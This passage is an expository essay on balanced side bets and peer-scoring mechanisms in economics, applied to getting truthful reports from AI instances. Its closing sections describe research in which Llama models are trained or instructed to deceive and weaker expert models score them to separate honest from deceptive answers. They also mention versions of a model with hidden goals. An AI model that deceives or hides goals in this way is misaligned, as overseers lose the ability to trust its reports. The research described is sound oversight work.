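
| Who bets | On whose report | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| A | B's | C |
| B | C's | A |
| C | A's | B |

If s(a, b) is what A's bet pays when A reports a and B reports b, A's total transfer is s(a, b) − s(b, c). The second term is what A pays for B's bet on C, and it doesn't depend on A's report. A therefore has the same reasons to report honestly as if the company were paying, and so do B and C. The three transfers sum to zero because each bet's payout is added to one transfer and subtracted from another.

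But some types may now expect to lose. Suppose the three modules are all light with probability ¼ and all heavy with probability ¼, and each of the six mixed combinations has probability 1/12. Any two instances then have the same table of probabilities as before. If A has a heavy module, its own bet is fair, but A also has to pay for B's bet, which is fair given what B knows but not given what A knows. A's finding makes it more likely that B and C both have heavy modules, in which case B wins. Given A's heavy module, this happens with probability ½, while B has a heavy module and C a light one with probability 1/6. A therefore expects to pay ½ × 4 − (1/6) × 8 = 2/3. If A has a light module, it expects to receive 2/3.

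This difficulty doesn't arise when types are independent, because A's information then doesn't help predict what B will win. *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets* (2026) uses independence to turn transfers that balance on average into transfers that balance in every case, and notes that this step can fail when types are correlated.

The repair example has a solution. Kosenok and Severinov work out balanced bets for three agents with this kind of symmetric prior. If all three reports agree, nobody pays. Otherwise the odd one out pays the other two equally, say 6 each. A truthful instance is the odd one out one time in six, when it pays 12, and is in the agreeing pair one time in three, when it receives 6. It therefore expects to break even whichever kind of module it has. A light type that claims to be heavy is the odd one out half the time and in the agreeing pair one time in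 three. It expects to lose 6 − 2 = 4, which cancels its gain from the lie.

The company still pays for the repairs but no longer has to fund any bets, and no type expects to lose by taking part. An honest instance can now lose up to 12 on the bets, compared with 8 before. The scheme is fair to both types because this prior is symmetric between light and heavy. Other priors need more complicated transfers, and for some, no suitable transfers exist.

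### The general conditions

The 1990 paper by d'Aspremont and colleagues also shows that, for nearly all beliefs, a designer with at least three agents and finitely many types can use balanced transfers to get truthful reports and make the decision worth most to the agents in total. "Nearly all" means that an arbitrarily small change can remove any exception, and that beliefs that aren't exceptions stay that way under small enough changes. The result holds whatever the agents' preferences, provided each agent's value depends on its own type and all value money in the same way. It does not include a participation constraint.

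D'Aspremont, Crémer and Gérard-Varet (2004), in *Balanced Bayesian Mechanisms*, identify two conditions on beliefs that explain when balance is possible.

- Condition C: for any schedule that sets a total for each combination of reports, the designer can collect that total from the agents without giving any of them a reason to lie.
- Condition B: some set of transfers sums to zero in every case and makes truth strictly the best choice for every type, if the others are truthful.

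Every incentive-compatible mechanism can be turned into a balanced one if and only if condition C holds. The designer runs the original mechanism and then collects from the agents whatever it paid out. Condition B is necessary and sufficient for carrying out every decision rule with a balanced budget, including rules that don't serve the agents' interests. As in Crémer and McLean's construction, the designer scales up the transfers until they outweigh anything an agent could gain by lying. Condition B holds exactly when condition C and the separation condition both hold. With two agents, condition C holds only if their types are independent, and condition B never holds.

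The paper also extends the ring to any number of agents, using a proper scoring rule that pays the logarithm of the probability an agent gave to what happened. The designer arranges the agents in a circle and scores each one twice, each time leaving one neighbour's report out of the forecast and having that neighbour pay the score. This works if an agent's types differ in their beliefs about the remaining agents, as they nearly always do.

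D'Aspremont and colleagues guarantee only that, before learning its type, an agent doesn't expect to lose. They think this is appropriate for joint research ventures and supplier contracts, which the parties often sign before they have any private information. In the ring, an instance that signs up before opening its module expects to break even, since it is equally likely to gain or lose 2/3. If it then finds that the module is heavy, it would rather leave.

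Kosenok and Severinov find that if every agent satisfies convex independence and the common prior satisfies a further condition, identifiability, the designer can carry out any decision rule whose average total value to the agents isn't negative. The agents report truthfully, their transfers sum to zero in every case, and no type expects to lose by taking part. The designer can also divide the expected surplus among the agents and their types in any way. If either condition fails, there are preferences for which no mechanism can do all this and still make the best decision for the group.

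If the combinations of reports occur with different frequencies from those in the prior, the designer knows that something is wrong. Identifiability requires that, for any such frequencies, the designer can rule out at least one agent as the sole liar. The designer can do this if, when the agent makes a particular report, the others' reports follow a pattern that the agent could not have produced by lying alone.

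If there are only two agents and their reports match too rarely, either could be the liar. With three agents, if A lies, its reports match B's and C's too rarely, but B's and C's reports still match each other as often as they should.

Somebody has to receive the fines, so the designer needs an agent it can clear. Convex independence ensures that any lie by a single agent changes the pattern of reports, so the designer can fine the lie. Suppose balanced transfers average zero for truthful agents and less than zero for every lone liar, but under some report frequencies the designer can't clear anyone. Under those frequencies, each agent's average transfer would be a mixture of the zero that truthful types get and the negative amounts that liars get. No agent's average would be positive and at least one would be negative, so the total would be negative. But balanced transfers sum to zero, so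 no such transfers exist.

Almost all priors are identifiable with at least four agents, or with three agents if at least one has three or more types. Convex independence also holds for almost all priors, unless an agent has too many types. With two agents, no prior satisfies both conditions, because only independent priors are identifiable and they violate convex independence.

Three agents with two types each, as in the repair example, are a special case in which 87.5% of priors are identifiable. In one prior that is not, the number of heavy modules is even with probability ¾, the four combinations with an even number are equally likely, and so are the four with an odd number. A's finding changes its beliefs about B and C taken together, so convex independence holds. But a lie by any of the three agents makes an odd count more frequent in the same way, so the designer can't tell who lied.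 After almost any slight change to these probabilities, balanced bets can again produce truthful reports, but for some preferences, some type will expect to lose by taking part.

Even when both conditions hold, an honest agent can sometimes lose, as the odd one out does in the repair example. Kosenok and Severinov note that their result does not hold in general if the designer must rule out such losses. *Ex-Post Individually Rational, Budget-Balanced Mechanisms* (Severinov and Song, 2010) studies which decision rules remain possible under that requirement and what rents the agents keep.

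### When AI agents need balanced bets

Balance matters when AI agents compete for something in fixed supply. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies language-model agents that compete for a limited number of slots by reporting their own relevance. A company that divides a fixed amount of computing power among A, B and C faces a similar limit if it settles their bets in computing power, since whatever one instance wins has to come from the others or from a reserve. A reserve makes the problem much easier because the transfers then only have to balance on average, and a company that runs many jobs can cover the losses on some with the surplus from others. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's 1982 paper shows that, with a common prior and finitely many types, transfers that balance on average are always compatible with truthful reports and the best decision for the group.

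Balance also matters when the agents have different owners and no owner wants to fund the others' bets. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) studies agents that interact over shared communication protocols, including in a sealed-bid auction where truthful bidding is the best strategy. Whether the agents bid truthfully depended on the model, so a sound payment rule may not be enough to make an agent honest. If owners can withdraw an agent after it has seen its private information, the mechanism also has to satisfy the participation constraint for every type, and the ring may not be enough.

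A developer that rewards a model during training doesn't need balanced bets, because giving one instance more reward doesn't leave less for another. The developer can use bets that two agents couldn't fund between themselves. In an example from *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025), two agents each receive 1 if their reports agree and lose 1 if they don't. An agent's expected payoff is 0.54 if it tells the truth and −0.74 if it lies, and whoever runs the scheme pays out 2 each time the reports agree.

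## The case against side bets

Crémer and McLean thought real auctions contradicted their theorem, and many economists since have felt that its conclusion is too strong. If it described the world, people would hardly ever profit from knowing something others don't. *The relevance of private information in mechanism design* (Neeman, 2004) quotes McAfee and Reny's own remark that such results "cast doubt on the value of the current mechanism design paradigm". Critics trace the problem to the two assumptions that an agent's beliefs about the others reveal its preferences and that the designer knows exactly what each type believes.

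### Two types with the same beliefs

Neeman drops the first assumption. His agents are risk-neutral, can bear any loss and don't collude, so side bets should work well on them.

The repair example shows what goes wrong. Suppose half of the instances that find a heavy module also have a tool that cuts the repair effort from 6 to 3, so that A now has three types. Having the tool gives an instance no information about the other modules or about which other instances have the tool.

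| A's type | How often | Effort of the repair | Probability that B finds heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | ½ | 2 | 1/3 |
| Heavy, with the tool | ¼ | 3 | 2/3 |
| Heavy, without the tool | ¼ | 6 | 2/3 |

The bet that pays 4 or costs 8 still stops a light type from claiming to be heavy. But the two heavy types hold the same beliefs, so they expect the same amount from any bet on B's report. The company must pay an average of 6 to an instance without the tool, and an instance with the tool can make the same report and keep 3. If a repair is worth 12, the company keeps 8 on average, compared with 8.75 if it could see everything. If it is worth only 8, the company does best to refuse every heavy repair by an instance without the tool, although each is worth 2 more than it costs. Within this pair of types, the company must again either pay rent to get truthful reports or leave useful work undone.

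Some decisions can't be implemented whatever the company pays. Suppose it wants to save instances with the tool for other work, so it orders heavy repairs only from those without it. It has to pay at least 6 on average for these repairs, so an instance with the tool gains at least 3 by denying that it has the tool. The company could pay 3 for admitting to the tool, but then an instance without the tool would claim to have it and collect 3 for doing nothing. To prevent that, the company would have to pay 9 for the repair, which raises the gain from denying the tool to 6, and so on without end. The quadratic score that Bergemann and colleagues use doesn't help, because it separates only types with different beliefs.

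Neeman's example is a public good, which benefits everyone once it exists. Two agents each value it at 0 or 1. If their values are independent and the good costs between 2/3 and 1, no voluntary scheme can always provide it when at least one of them values it, because each agent is tempted to claim a value of 0 and let the other pay. If the values match with probability 2/3, side bets solve the problem and leave the agents with no surplus. Neeman then adds a third type, which values the good at 0 but has the same beliefs as the type that values it at 1. A designer can still use bets to learn each agent's beliefs for free. But when both agents hold the beliefs of the high type, their values are independent, and they are again tempted to free-ride.

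He proves that this happens whenever there is a common prior. The agents' values are independent given everyone's beliefs, because A's beliefs already reflect anything A's value reveals about B's.

The consequences are worse in large groups. Suppose the cost per agent never falls below some fixed amount and, whatever an agent believes, each possible value, including zero, has at least some small fixed probability. As the group grows, the probability that a voluntary, self-financing scheme provides the good falls to zero, even if the good is worth far more than it costs. A single report hardly affects the decision, so most agents can claim a value of zero with almost no risk of losing the good.

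In small groups, the damage depends on how common the troublesome types are. Neeman's inefficiency gradually disappears as the third type becomes rarer. If only 1% of the instances with heavy modules had the tool, the average rent would be 0.015. So the objection is strong only if agents with the same evidence often differ in what they want. Neeman thinks this is the normal case, because economists traditionally treat beliefs and preferences as coming from separate processes. In Crémer and McLean's model, a single characteristic, such as a bidder's value, determines both.

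### The dispute over what is typical

A defender of side bets can answer that two types with exactly the same beliefs would be a coincidence. If the number of types is fixed, the priors with such coincidences have zero volume in the space of all priors. Economists call a property "generic" if it fails only on a negligible set like this.

In *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, Heifetz and Neeman (2006) object to fixing the number of types, since nothing limits how many types a situation might require. They also argue that the set of priors should include mixtures, because a designer that could reasonably hold either of two priors could also be unsure which is right, and so hold a weighted average of them.

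Averaging different priors supports the critics' case. Suppose the company thinks that with probability 0.9 no instance has the tool, and that with probability 0.1 half of the instances with heavy modules have it. The instances know which case they are in. The second case still contains two types with the same beliefs and different costs, and averaging with other priors does not remove them. Heifetz and Neeman show that the priors under which beliefs determine preferences are like one edge of a triangle, in that averaging a point on the edge with a point off it always gives a point off the edge.

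Heifetz and Neeman show that the priors that allow full extraction, meaning that the designer can take the entire surplus, form a "shy" set. Shyness extends the idea of zero volume to spaces with infinitely many dimensions, such as a space of priors with any number of types. Ordinary volume doesn't work in such a space because a ball of any size has room for infinitely many smaller balls of equal size that don't overlap. If the small balls had any volume, the large one would have infinite volume. Heifetz and Neeman show that the set is shy by finding a direction in which every straight line meets it at one point at most.

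*On the genericity of full surplus extraction in mechanism design* (Barelli, 2009) reached the same conclusion without mixing priors, as long as the number of types isn't fixed. *The genericity of beliefs-determine-preferences models revisited* (Chen and Xiong, 2011) found difficulties in Barelli's argument. It defined the models differently, following an idea of Heifetz and Neeman's, and proved the opposite.

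Barelli, like Chen and Xiong, uses "generic" in a topological sense, based on nearness rather than volume. A set is open if any small enough change to a member leaves it in the set, and dense if it has members arbitrarily close to every point. A set is topologically generic if it contains the intersection of some sequence of open, dense sets.

A set can be large in this sense and small in volume. For example, suppose we list all the fractions between 0 and 1, then put an interval of length 1/20 around the first, one of length 1/40 around the second, and so on, halving the length each time. Together the intervals form an open set, which is dense because there are fractions in every part of the line between 0 and 1. But their total length is at most 1/10, so they miss at least nine-tenths of that line. Heifetz and Neeman can therefore both be right about volume without contradicting Chen and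 Xiong on nearness.

The two sides also disagree less than their main results suggest. Heifetz and Neeman accept that arbitrarily close to every prior there are others that allow full extraction. In the mixed example above, the company loses at most 0.075 on average because of the tool, which still counts as a failure of full extraction. Heifetz and Neeman conjecture that the priors under which a designer can take nearly everything are not negligible, even by their own measure.

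Chen and Xiong (2013), in *Genericity and Robustness of Full Surplus Extraction*, extend the topological result from beliefs that determine preferences to extraction itself. They show that a mechanism that works for one prior works nearly as well for all nearby priors. Gizatulina and Hellwig (2017), in *The Generic Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction*, explain the method. The designer takes a prior with finitely many types, to which Crémer and McLean's theorem applies, and slightly lowers every payment. Under a nearby prior, almost all types still take part and pay almost as much, and the designer turns away the few that would lose.

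An example from Heifetz and Neeman shows why the discount matters. A mechanism takes the full surplus from a bidder who values the object at 2. If his value is slightly below 2, he stays out and revenue drops sharply. Heifetz and Neeman use the example to support a conjecture that the best mechanism for one prior can do much worse at a neighbouring one. A small discount would keep this bidder in. But as Gizatulina and Hellwig point out, the method requires a designer who can turn away one agent without affecting the others. A company can do this with one instance's repair, but it would be impossible with a public good that nobody can be kept from enjoying.

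Gizatulina and Hellwig argue for genericity in a way that doesn't require turning anyone away. They study the belief map, the function that assigns to each type its beliefs about the other agents. If types vary along a line, the map traces a curve through the space of beliefs, and two types share beliefs where the curve crosses itself. In a plane, such a crossing usually survives a small nudge to the curve, but in three or more dimensions a tiny nudge separates the strands. Gizatulina and Hellwig (2014) use this idea to show that beliefs typically determine preferences, with or without a common prior. Full extraction also requires that no type's beliefs be an average of other types' beliefs, and their later paper shows that this too is typical when there are infinitely many possible outcomes to bet on.

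A nudge of this kind wouldn't help the company much. Suppose an instance with a heavy module thinks B will report "heavy" with probability 0.66 if it has the tool itself and 0.67 if it doesn't. Beliefs now determine preferences, but to deter a lie worth 3, the company has to pay an instance that denies having the tool 99 when B reports "heavy" and charge it 201 when B reports "light". If the company's estimate of either probability is off by 0.01, the bet is mispriced by 3, as much as the lie is worth. Whether two types' beliefs are exactly equal therefore matters less to a designer than whether they are far enough apart compared with the errors in its own estimates.

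### When the designer doesn't know the beliefs

Gizatulina and Hellwig agree with Heifetz and Neeman that full extraction is unlikely in the real world. They attribute this to the second assumption, because a designer will rarely know the agents' belief maps as precisely as the bets require.

The original repair example, without the tool, shows how precisely the company must know the probability that the findings match. The company set its prize of 4 and penalty of 8 assuming that this probability is 2/3. Suppose A and B know that it is really 0.6. An honest instance with a heavy module then expects 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 8 = −0.8 from the bet, so it loses by taking part. An instance that has a light module but claims a heavy one expects to gain 4 + 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 8 = 0.8.

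The company could also ask A for its beliefs, and a proper scoring rule would make A's answer honest even if the company had no idea what to expect. But a light type could still claim a heavy module while honestly putting the chance that B reports "heavy" at 40%. The company would notice the mismatch only if it knew what heavy types believe.

The economist Robert Wilson made a general version of this complaint in 1987. Heifetz and Neeman report that he thought progress in game theory depended on assuming less and less common knowledge among the participants. In *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling*, Fu, Haghpanah and colleagues (2018) describe "Wilson's principle" that auction rules should depend as little as possible on the details of the distribution of values, because these are difficult or impossible to learn. In *Maximizing Revenue with Limited Correlation*, Albert,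 Conitzer and Lopomo cite their earlier result that even slight uncertainty about a bidder's beliefs can leave the best mechanism earning no more than a take-it-or-leave-it price.

Bergemann and Morris's *Robust Mechanism Design* (2005) applies the principle in its strongest form, asking which decisions a designer can carry out whatever the agents believe about each other and about each other's beliefs. If the designer can set each agent's payment freely, these are the decisions it can carry out in an ex post equilibrium, where an agent would still report truthfully after learning everyone else's type.

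One half of this holds because if truth is best for every combination of the others' types, it is also best on average, whatever probabilities the agent gives to the combinations. The other half follows from the case of an agent that is certain of what the others will report. A light and a heavy instance might both be certain that B will report "heavy". They then have the same beliefs, like the two heavy types in the tool example, so no bet can separate them. Heifetz and Neeman note that a model containing every possible type has this problem throughout, because it pairs every belief with every value.

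Side bets then no longer help the company in the repair example. The company orders a repair after either report, so an instance that is certain of B's report makes whichever report pays more. To keep it honest, the company must pay the same for "light" and "heavy" for any given report by B. An instance with a heavy module might be certain of either report by B, so the payment has to be at least 6 whichever report B makes. The company therefore pays 6 whatever the reports are, and a light type again keeps 4.

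The designer can charge the entry fees in the auction example only if it can compel bidders to take part, since a bidder who is certain that the other will bid 100 would rather stay out. Even then, the fees only collect money and don't make reports more truthful.

### Beliefs within a range

Planning for every possible belief is very cautious. A company that knows one team wrote all the modules can reasonably expect their states to match more often than not. Several economists have therefore studied designers with partial knowledge. Zhou (2025), for example, judges mechanisms by their worst-case performance over all distributions that fit what the designer knows, including in auctions where bidders' beliefs about each other are unclear.

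*Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon, 2018) applies this approach to side bets. The designer knows only that each type's beliefs lie in some set, and wants payments that work for every belief in that set. The same mathematics covers agents who are unsure what to believe and who prefer one option to another only if it is better under every belief they consider possible.

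Full extraction is possible if no type has a possible belief that is a weighted average of the other types' possible beliefs. This is a version of convex independence for sets, and it is the same as Crémer and McLean's condition when each type has only one possible belief.

In their main example, the designer gives weight 1 − ε to its original estimate of a type's beliefs and weight ε to arbitrary beliefs. In the repair example, ε = 0.1 means that an instance with a heavy module gives B a probability between 0.6 and 0.7 of reporting "heavy", and an instance with a light module gives it between 0.3 and 0.4. The ranges don't overlap, so the condition holds. The company now needs a prize of 8 and a penalty of 12. An honest heavy type breaks even at a probability of 0.6 and expects to gain at any higher probability. A light type that lies breaks even at 0.4 and expects to lose at any lower probability.

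Lopomo and colleagues prove that if the original beliefs satisfy convex independence, full extraction is always possible for small enough ε. But their definition of full extraction only requires that an honest agent never expect to lose and that it break even under at least one of its possible beliefs. The agent may do much better under the others. If the original estimate of 2/3 is correct, the company keeps about 7.33 on average at ε = 0.1, compared with 8 when it knew the beliefs exactly. At ε = 0.2, the prize rises to 28 and the penalty to 32. An honest heavy type then expects to gain 8 from the bet, and the company keeps only 4, less than the 6 it would keep without any bets. Full extraction therefore stops being worthwhile for the company well before ε is large enough to make it impossible.

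At ε = ¼ the two ranges meet, and beyond that they overlap. At ε = 0.4, for example, either type might think B has a 40% or a 60% chance of reporting "heavy". At each of these beliefs, a light type must expect at least as much from reporting "light" as from reporting "heavy", and a heavy type must expect the reverse. So A's two reports must have the same expected payment at 40% and at 60%. Because B has only two possible reports, this means A's report can't affect its payment, whatever B reports. The company then does best to pay a flat 6.

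Lopomo and colleagues find the same pattern with more types. If the possible beliefs of every pair of types overlap enough, the designer can offer only one schedule of payments. They count this in the model's favour because it predicts simple contracts like those people use in practice.

Their result also changes the dispute about what is typical, because it shows that extraction here is neither generically possible nor generically impossible, whether genericity is defined topologically or by shyness. The condition holds when the types' possible beliefs form small sets that are far apart, and extraction fails when one type's set comfortably contains all the others. Both outcomes survive any small change to the sets, so neither case is negligible, and a designer has to find out how uncertain it is about its agents.

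### How much approximate knowledge is enough

Defenders of side bets can therefore reply that a designer doesn't need exact knowledge. Chen and Xiong's discount and Lopomo and colleagues' wider stakes both protect a mechanism against small errors. The size of the errors they can tolerate depends on how strongly the agents' information is related.

Take again two agents whose signals match with probability q, each able to gain g from a lie. The prize and penalty that deter the lie add up to g/(2q − 1). If the designer's estimate of q is wrong by d, the bet is mispriced by d times this sum, or

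dg/(2q − 1).

The effect of an error depends on its size relative to the gap between the two types' beliefs. One type gives probability q to the other agent's signal being high, and the other type gives it 1 − q. With an error of 0.05, the mispricing is about 6% of the gain from lying at q = 0.9, 15% at q = 2/3, and two and a half times the gain at q = 0.51. The designer can offset a modest mispricing by paying honest agents a little extra and raising the stakes. But if the possible error reaches half the gap, the types' ranges of possible beliefs meet, and no stakes are large enough.

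The reply also works only if Neeman's troublesome types are rare or do little harm. Better estimates of agents' beliefs don't separate two types that have the same beliefs. To tell instances with the tool from instances without it, the company would need other evidence, such as a test that only an instance with the tool can pass.

Finally, the designer needs a source for its approximate knowledge. Fu and colleagues show that a seller can extract the full surplus without knowing the distribution of values, if it has a finite list of candidates that each satisfy Crémer and McLean's condition and can observe a few draws from the real distribution. The guarantee holds only if the real distribution is on the list.

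## The case for side bets between AI instances

Two objections to side bets are weaker when the agents are AI instances. The first is that weak correlations call for enormous stakes, but a developer that uses training reward instead of money can multiply the stakes by a thousand without spending more. The second is that the designer has to know what the agents believe about each other. An auctioneer can only guess this, but a company running A, B and C can ask another language model for an estimate, or ask the instances themselves. The proposals of 2025 and 2026 each rely on one or both of these advantages. They all use peer scoring, which rewards an agent for how well its report predicts other agents' reports, without checking the reports against the truth.

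### Scores without an answer key

Peer scoring began with settings like product reviews, where nobody announces a product's true quality. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) credits Crémer and McLean, and d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, with showing that a designer can use correlated information to get truthful reports. The paper applies the idea to reviewers who, in the basic version, care only about what the website pays them.

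In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or poor. A good product satisfies 85% of buyers and a poor one 45%, so 65% of all buyers are satisfied. A disappointed buyer thinks the product is probably poor, but she still thinks the next buyer has a 54% chance of being satisfied. If the website paid reviewers for agreeing, she would expect to earn more by claiming that she was satisfied.

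The website instead works out what her report implies about her beliefs, and scores those beliefs against another buyer's report. "Disappointed" implies a probability of 0.54 that the other buyer is satisfied, and "satisfied" implies 0.71. The logarithmic rule pays the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so if she is disappointed, she expects −0.69 from saying so and −0.75 from claiming to be satisfied. She doesn't have to calculate any of this if she trusts the website to do it properly and the other reviewers to be honest.

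The method works if different experiences lead to different beliefs about another reviewer. This is the separation condition applied to one other agent, and Miller and colleagues show that for products like these it fails only by coincidence. The loss from lying is small here, but the buyer has no other reason to lie. If forming an opinion takes effort, the website can multiply the scores until the effort is worthwhile. However, the method requires the website to know all the percentages.

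The economist Drazen Prelec proposed a way around this in the same year, which he called the Bayesian truth serum. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how often the others will give each answer. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) describe the scoring rule in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual frequency to its predicted frequency, which is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The score is therefore positive if the answer is more common than predicted. A second term rewards accurate predictions.

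For a large crowd of buyers from the example above, the answers would earn the following.

| Product | Answer | Actual share | Predicted share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Satisfied | 85% | 68% | 0.22 |
| Good | Disappointed | 15% | 31% | −0.73 |
| Poor | Satisfied | 45% | 61% | −0.30 |
| Poor | Disappointed | 55% | 37% | 0.38 |

The disappointed buyer assigns a probability of 0.79 to the product being poor. She therefore expects 0.15 from telling the truth and −0.19 from claiming to be satisfied, even though she thinks most buyers are satisfied. Her own disappointment makes her think that disappointed buyers are more common than the others predict. The website no longer needs the prior, but the buyers must still share one, and the argument holds only for a large crowd.

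### Obedience as well as honesty

Neither scheme, in its basic form, accounts for respondents who have their own reasons to lie. Instance A has such a reason because it gains 4 by reporting a light module as heavy. Bergemann and colleagues do account for this, and their designer also wants to control what the agents do.

In the model with several agents, an AI's type includes its capabilities, its preferences, and its beliefs about the state of the world and about what the other agents can do, value and believe. The designer collects the agents' reports and sends each agent a private plan, which lists what to do for each thing the agent might later observe. After the agents have acted, each receives a reward that can depend on all the reports, all the actions and the true state of the world. The designer therefore has to learn the true state before giving the rewards, unless neither the plan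 nor the agents' preferences depend on that state.

If the agents' actions fit the plan, an agent receives

Λ(2p − S) − u.

Here p is the probability that the agent's reported type assigns to the reports the others actually made, and S is the sum of the squares of all that type's probabilities. The expression in brackets is the quadratic score, and Λ is its weight. The last term, u, is how much an agent of the reported type would value what happened. If the actions don't fit the plan, the reward is minus infinity. A developer might get the same effect by blocking actions that don't fit the plan, and Bergemann and colleagues treat permissions as an extreme kind of reward.

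For an honest agent, the subtracted u cancels the value it puts on the outcome, so only the score is left. The agent would gain nothing by departing from the plan and would lose an infinite amount. An agent that misreports its type keeps the difference between its own value for the outcome and the reported type's value. If M is now the largest such difference, the score outweighs the gain from any lie once Λ reaches M/δ, where δ is again the smallest squared distance between two types' beliefs. This works for any plan the agents can carry out, however much they dislike it, provided the separation condition holds and there are finitely many types.

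In the repair example, subtracting u reimburses A for the effort it reports. With only two types, light and heavy, Λ again has to be 18. If the findings matched with probability only 0.51, Λ would have to be 5,000, and A's reward would vary by 200 depending on B's report.

Bergemann and colleagues illustrate the result with two agents and a state of the world that is equally likely to be 1 or 0. In state 1, both agents have type H. In state 0, one agent, picked at random with equal probability, has type L and the other has type H. An agent of type L therefore knows that the other has type H, while an agent of type H assigns probability 2/3 to the other having type H and 1/3 to type L. The human wants both agents to choose the action that matches the state, but each agent always prefers action 1. Left alone, both would choose action 1, which matches the state half the time.

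The designer asks for both types and tells the agents to choose 1 only if both report H. The scores before weighting are as follows.

| | The other reports H | The other reports L |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reports H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Agent reports L | 1 | −1 |

An agent of type H expects (2/3)(7/9) + (1/3)(1/9) = 5/9 if it reports H and (2/3)(1) − (1/3)(1) = 1/3 if it reports L. An agent of type L expects 1 if it reports L and 7/9 if it reports H. In both cases, the expected payoff is 2/9 higher for a truthful report than for a false one, and the human always gets the right result.

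This example is easy because both types value the actions in the same way, so subtracting u removes the whole gain from lying. M is then zero, and any positive weight on the score is enough. The repair example is harder because the types differ in what the work costs them.

### What the designer has to know

Bergemann and colleagues call their result a benchmark in the spirit of Crémer and McLean, meant to show why scoring agents against each other can work. The result assumes that rewards are "free" and "unbounded", which is open to doubt, and that the designer knows the belief map.

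Side bets don't require a common prior. Suppose A thinks that B's finding matches its own 90% of the time, while the company thinks the figure is 67%. The company can still score A using A's figure, if it knows that figure. The agents only have to consider possible everything the designer considers possible. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) also does without a common prior, in a setting where agents report and act repeatedly. There, anything an agent learns from its rewards changes its later beliefs and incentives, so the designer also has to commit to what it will disclose.

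Neeman's objection matters most to a developer worried about hidden goals. Suppose two possible versions of A have read the same light module, and one of them has a hidden goal. That version might expect other instances of the same model to share the goal, in which case the developer could use the score to distinguish the two versions. But the developer would have to know how strongly the version with the hidden goal expects this.

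Bergemann and colleagues accept that mechanisms should not depend on the fine details of what agents believe about each other, and suggest more robust mechanisms as a next step. They also say that current AI agents may not have such sophisticated beliefs.

### An expert model in place of the belief map

Qiu and colleagues had already proposed, in January 2026, to get the probabilities from another language model. Their method gives models three roles. The source is the model whose answer is being scored, the target is another model that has answered the same question, and the expert predicts the target's answer, once with the source's answer in view and once without it. The source earns

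log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer),

where both probabilities come from the expert. A source does well if its answer helps the expert predict the target's. Each participant takes its turn as source and as target with the others, and doesn't know which role it has. The method can also pay the expert, by the logarithmic rule, for accurate probabilities.

Suppose A is the source, B is the target, and the expert knows that one team wrote all the modules. Without A's report, the expert gives a probability of ½ to B reporting "heavy". If A reports "heavy", this rises to 2/3. A then scores log(4/3) = 0.29 if B also reports "heavy" and log(2/3) = −0.41 if B reports "light". If A has a heavy module, its expected score is 0.06. If it has a light module, its expected score is −0.17 for reporting "heavy" and 0.06 for reporting "light". An expert that didn't know who wrote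 the modules might make the same prediction with or without A's report, and A would then score zero whatever it reported.

Theorem 1 of Qiu and colleagues assumes that all participants and experts share a prior over the participants' private answers. Honest answers from participants and honest probabilities from experts then form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher expected payoff. The experts are honest because the logarithmic rule is proper. An honest participant's expected score against another honest participant is the mutual information between their answers, which measures how much one answer helps to predict the other. A participant can't increase this by altering its answer, because the altered answer depends only on the original and so can't contain more information about the other participant's answer. The same is true if the other participant also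 alters its answer, so no dishonest equilibrium gives a higher expected payoff.

In the theorem, the score is a participant's whole payoff. But A also gains 4 from lying, and to outweigh that the company would have to multiply the score by about 17, close to the weight of 18 that the quadratic score needs. Qiu and colleagues also prove a version that allows for different priors if the pool of models is large and varied enough.

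In the experiments, the expert reads three earlier questions with the answers of two students, Alice and Bob, who stand for the source and the target. It then reads a new question with Alice's answer. The researchers measure the probability that the expert gives to Bob's actual answer, word by word, then repeat the measurement without Alice's answers. Typical answers are 300 to 1,000 words long and include the reasoning, so most of the score comes from the reasoning rather than the final answer.

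### What the experiments found

To test the method as a training reward, Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to deceive, using 50,000 deceptive answers. This lowered its accuracy. They then asked four copies of the original model 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas. One copy had instructions to deceive. The researchers ranked the copies' answers to each question using predictions from the expert, a model with only 135 million parameters. They paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones and trained the deceptive model on 120,000 such pairs to prefer the higher-scoring answer. They used the correct answers only to measure accuracy at the end.

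This training recovered most of the lost accuracy. It did better than training on the verdicts of a model that judged each answer directly, even when that judge had 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained on half the questions and found that the improvement carried over to the other half. The same training changed the original Llama model little, which is consistent with that model already being honest on these questions. The clear gain therefore came from undoing a fault that the researchers had introduced.

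They also tested whether the scores distinguished honest answers from deceptive ones. The participants were copies of one model with honest or deceptive instructions, and the experts had between 135 million and 7 billion parameters. The scores separated the answers better when the participants were much larger than the expert. Direct judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, whereas peer scoring still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert.

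Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A capable juror can work out most of the answer alone, so a witness makes little difference. A weak juror has to rely on the witness, so an honest witness helps a lot and a lying one does a lot of damage, which widens the gap between their scores.

Results for individual pairs of models are less regular, so the size gap can't be the only thing that matters. A 360-million-parameter expert gave the honest copy the higher score on 80% of questions when the participants had 3 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter expert did so on 81% of questions with participants of 1.5 billion, but a 3-billion-parameter expert did so on only 44% with participants of 7 billion, which is worse than chance.

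A strong expert can even be a handicap. Another test measured how well scores correlated with whether each answer was correct, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer scoring | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

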